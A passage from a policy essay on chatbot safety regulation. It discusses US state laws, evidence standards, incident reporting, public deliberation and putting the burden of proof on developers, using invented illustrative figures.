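Many of the laws require "reasonable measures" to prevent a harm. A company that takes them may comply even if some users are injured, so the tolerable level of harm depends on what a court or an attorney general considers reasonable. Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules in August 2026, which may clarify the standard there.

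Other provisions appear to set the limit at zero. Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Because a language model's replies are partly random, almost any chatbot could be capable of them. New York's ban on flattery raises a similar problem. Suppose the law covers the hypothetical service. To use invented figures, if 500,000 children in the state each receive 1,000 replies a year and one reply in 100,000 is flattering, the company would break the law 5,000 times a year. The attorney general could not sue over every reply, so the real limit would be the rate at which the office decided to act. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst who spoke to Levy, adds that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell prohibited behaviour from ordinary conversation.

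California's time limits come closest to a numerical threshold. They restrict exposure, as workplace limits on asbestos do, but the evidence that long daily use causes harm is much weaker than the evidence that asbestos does.

### Acting on weak evidence

JCOTS finds little scientific evidence that chatbot design causes emotional harm across the population, yet it recommends legislation anyway. It bases its argument on social media, where it considers companies' promises to protect children largely ineffective, and where governments that waited for conclusive research still don't have it. A 2019 review of more than 80 reviews and major studies of digital technology and adolescents found a small negative association with well-being, mostly from weak studies with conflicting results. The review's author and colleagues later told the UK government that severe harm to some children still justified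 action, noting that documented harm to individuals had been enough to force changes to other unsafe products.

The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. If years of research have found only a small association, social media may do little harm to most young people, and strict rules for all of them may do more harm than good. JCOTS acknowledges that legislators must weigh the dangers of waiting against those of untested rules. Its case is strongest for measures that place little burden on users or produce evidence, such as incident reports. It is weaker for alerts to parents or the emergency services, which might stop some people from confiding in anyone.

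JCOTS also proposes that, after one year, Virginia review the information its law produces. The review could show whether companies were filing useful reports, but not whether the law had reduced harm. With no earlier figures for comparison, the first year's reports would mainly reflect how carefully each company had looked for harm.

#### Licences for adventure activities

Britain decided to license adventure activities after four people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993. That decision is a precedent for acting on public concern when the measured risk is low.

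One argument for the decision is that a death rate doesn't capture everything people objected to. Parents had entrusted their children to an organisation that was supposed to understand the dangers. Neither a teenager nor a parent can easily judge whether an instructor is competent, but a licensing inspector can. An elected government may also reasonably decide that its citizens want more protection for children than a calculation of average risk would provide.

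The argument against is that public concern follows publicity, so governments may spend money where it saves few lives. Suppose licensing cost £1 million a year and prevented one death every ten years (invented figures). Each death prevented would cost £10 million, more than four times the value HSE gives a fatal injury. A gross disproportion factor of 10 would justify the scheme, but a factor of 3 would not. Some centres might also close, and children would lose activities that most of them do safely. Public concern also does nothing for people whose injuries go unnoticed, such as 40 million chatbot users who each become slightly lonelier.

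Chatbots resemble the canoeing case in some ways, since teenagers use a commercial service whose dangers they can't assess. But a death on a canoeing trip is hard to miss, so the British government could be fairly confident that there were few. The number of known chatbot deaths is low partly because nobody systematically looks for them. A government that licensed chatbots might therefore be responding to a risk larger than it appeared, and would have less reason to assume the public was overreacting.

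### Courts and clinicians

Courts can force a company to hand over documents that researchers and legislators never see. JCOTS notes that evidence on how social media companies treated safety emerged gradually from lawsuits, whistleblowers and journalists. In one case brought by New Mexico's attorney general, Meta faced a $375 million verdict for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms.

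Courts usually act after someone has been injured, and they decide one dispute at a time. A jury that finds a company careless has in effect decided that the company should have prevented more harm, but the jury needn't specify how much more, and another jury could disagree. Courts are also badly placed to deal with conduct that raises everyone's risk slightly, because few plaintiffs could prove that it caused their own injury.

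States can avoid that difficulty by suing over conduct. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI over a chatbot called Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". The board could object to the false claim without proving that anyone became ill. Courts may eventually limit what legislatures can do too. Lawyers disagree about whether the US Constitution protects a chatbot's replies as speech, or a user's right to read them. JCOTS considers it too early to know whether anyone will challenge the state laws on these grounds.

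Clinicians know more than judges or legislators about what harms a person in crisis. The American Psychological Association has recommended safeguards for adolescents and warned that age is an unreliable guide to maturity. Most chatbot laws give clinicians no formal role. Of the 12 laws that Tobey and colleagues examined, only Oregon's requires providers to use clinical expertise. This requirement applies when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has suggested sources of help. Hawaii's law refers indirectly to clinical practice by requiring "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts.

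Professional bodies could do more to define unsafe replies and estimate how dangerous they are, but they would first have to settle their own disagreements about such replies. Clinicians also see ill people more often than people a chatbot has helped, so their experience may make the product look worse than it is. Their training gives them no special authority to decide how much privacy a million users should give up to prevent one death.

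### Users, families and the public

Users and bereaved families bear the harm, and they often know details no one else knows. A parent who has read months of transcripts can describe how a child's conversations changed, which a monthly count of unsafe replies would not show. Adam Raine's family has already influenced policy, since California named its law after him.

However, families can represent only the harms they know about, and nobody campaigns for the people whose deaths a chatbot prevents. Families who have lost someone might understandably prefer a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide, even though more users died with that chatbot in the earlier hypothetical comparison than with one that responded better to crises.

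Young people have even less influence. JCOTS observes that companies and governments often design online services and the rules for them without consulting minors, which can make protections ineffective or unfair. It recommends that Virginia's legislators seek out young people and youth organisations before introducing another bill, and that the state study ways to involve them in writing it.

Opinion polls are a poor substitute for such consultation. An Ipsos survey that JCOTS cites found that 60% of Americans want the government to regulate AI so that its outputs do not cause harm. That result doesn't show how much harm they would accept or what they would give up to reduce it.

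A deliberative panel could ask those questions directly. A legislature might select 100 adults and teenagers at random and give them several weekends to hear from engineers, clinicians, bereaved families and people who say a chatbot helped them. The panel would then choose between specific versions of a service, after seeing estimates of how many deaths each would cause and prevent. The organisers could describe the same risk in two ways, as 1 in a million for each user and as 800 deaths a year. If members accepted the first description and rejected the second, they would have to discuss why before agreeing on a limit.

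Some participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues doubted that the public has enough technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to let a panel estimate the risk, but choosing a tolerable level requires less technical knowledge if someone explains the estimates and their uncertainty. A more serious weakness is that whoever writes the panel's questions and selects its witnesses can influence its answer. The panel would also have no mandate from voters. It might therefore work best as an adviser to the legislature, which could reject its limit but would have to explain why in public.

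### Evidence that only companies hold

Regulators, legislatures, courts, clinicians and families each see only a few cases unless they have the company's conversation records, so they can't tell whether a terrible conversation was one in a thousand or one in a hundred million.

Companies can also benefit from this ignorance. JCOTS quotes researchers Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who argue that corporations in several fields have used the difficulty of reaching scientific answers to delay accountability. A company can say that no study proves its product harmful while withholding the data such a study would need.

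Several proposals would require companies to disclose more. One of the bills Virginia's legislature considered in 2026 would have made large chatbot operators report any known death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to their product within 15 days. The other would have made companies publish an anonymised catalogue of incidents and the results of their safety tests. The EU Code requires signatories to report deaths within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's mental health within 15. It also requires them to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models.

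How many deaths a company must report depends on how certain it must be that its model caused them. The Code requires a report even if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused a death. With the relative risk of 1.2 used earlier, about one in six suicides among the hypothetical service's users would be an extra death. If one in six counts as a reasonable likelihood, the company would have to report all of the 96,000 suicides a year that it knew about. If the phrase means "more likely than not", the company might report only the few where transcripts strongly implicate the model.

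A company can also report only what it knows, which gives it a reason not to look. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to search news stories, police reports, research papers and incident databases. Those searches would miss a user who died without telling anyone about the chatbot.

Information disclosed to an official may not reach anyone else. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a summary by a service that tracks legislation, says that audit reports under California's new law will remain confidential. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank with auditors and can protect users' privacy, but researchers couldn't check an auditor's conclusions or combine results from several companies. Publishing the totals, the definitions and the error rates of the detectors wouldn't reveal anyone's conversations.

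### Putting the burden of proof on developers

In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan examined, the company bears the burden of showing that its product is safe. A chatbot regulator could apply the same rule, so that missing evidence would count against the company, as it does under ALARP.

California already does this for users' ages. Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). JCOTS suggests a similar approach to exemptions. Many laws exempt whole categories, such as customer service chatbots, but Virginia could instead exempt products whose makers have demonstrated their safeguards in a risk assessment. It could also exempt products with built-in restrictions, such as no memory of earlier conversations.

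No company could prove before release that a new chatbot rarely injures people. Showing that severe injuries affect fewer than one user in a million a year takes about 3 million user-years without such an injury, and the company can't accumulate those until people are using the product. A regulator who insisted on such proof would block safer versions along with dangerous ones, leaving users with whatever was already available.

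The regulator could instead ask for the evidence available at each stage. Before a release, the company might have to show that its chatbot replied safely in 1,500 risky test conversations, which would put the rate of unsafe replies below 0.2% in conversations like those. It could then release the new version to 1% of users and check whether the rate was similar in real conversations. Once the chatbot was in general use, the company would have to let independent researchers link its records to hospital and death records, with privacy safeguards.

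If the company refused to share its data, the regulator could assume that each unsafe reply was as dangerous as experts considered plausible. In the previous section's example, that assumption limited unsafe replies to 0.2% of risky conversations, but the regulator could raise the limit if research showed that such replies were less dangerous. This would give a company that expected good results a reason to share its data. A company might still prefer to refuse if it expected bad results, but it would have to meet the strictest limit.
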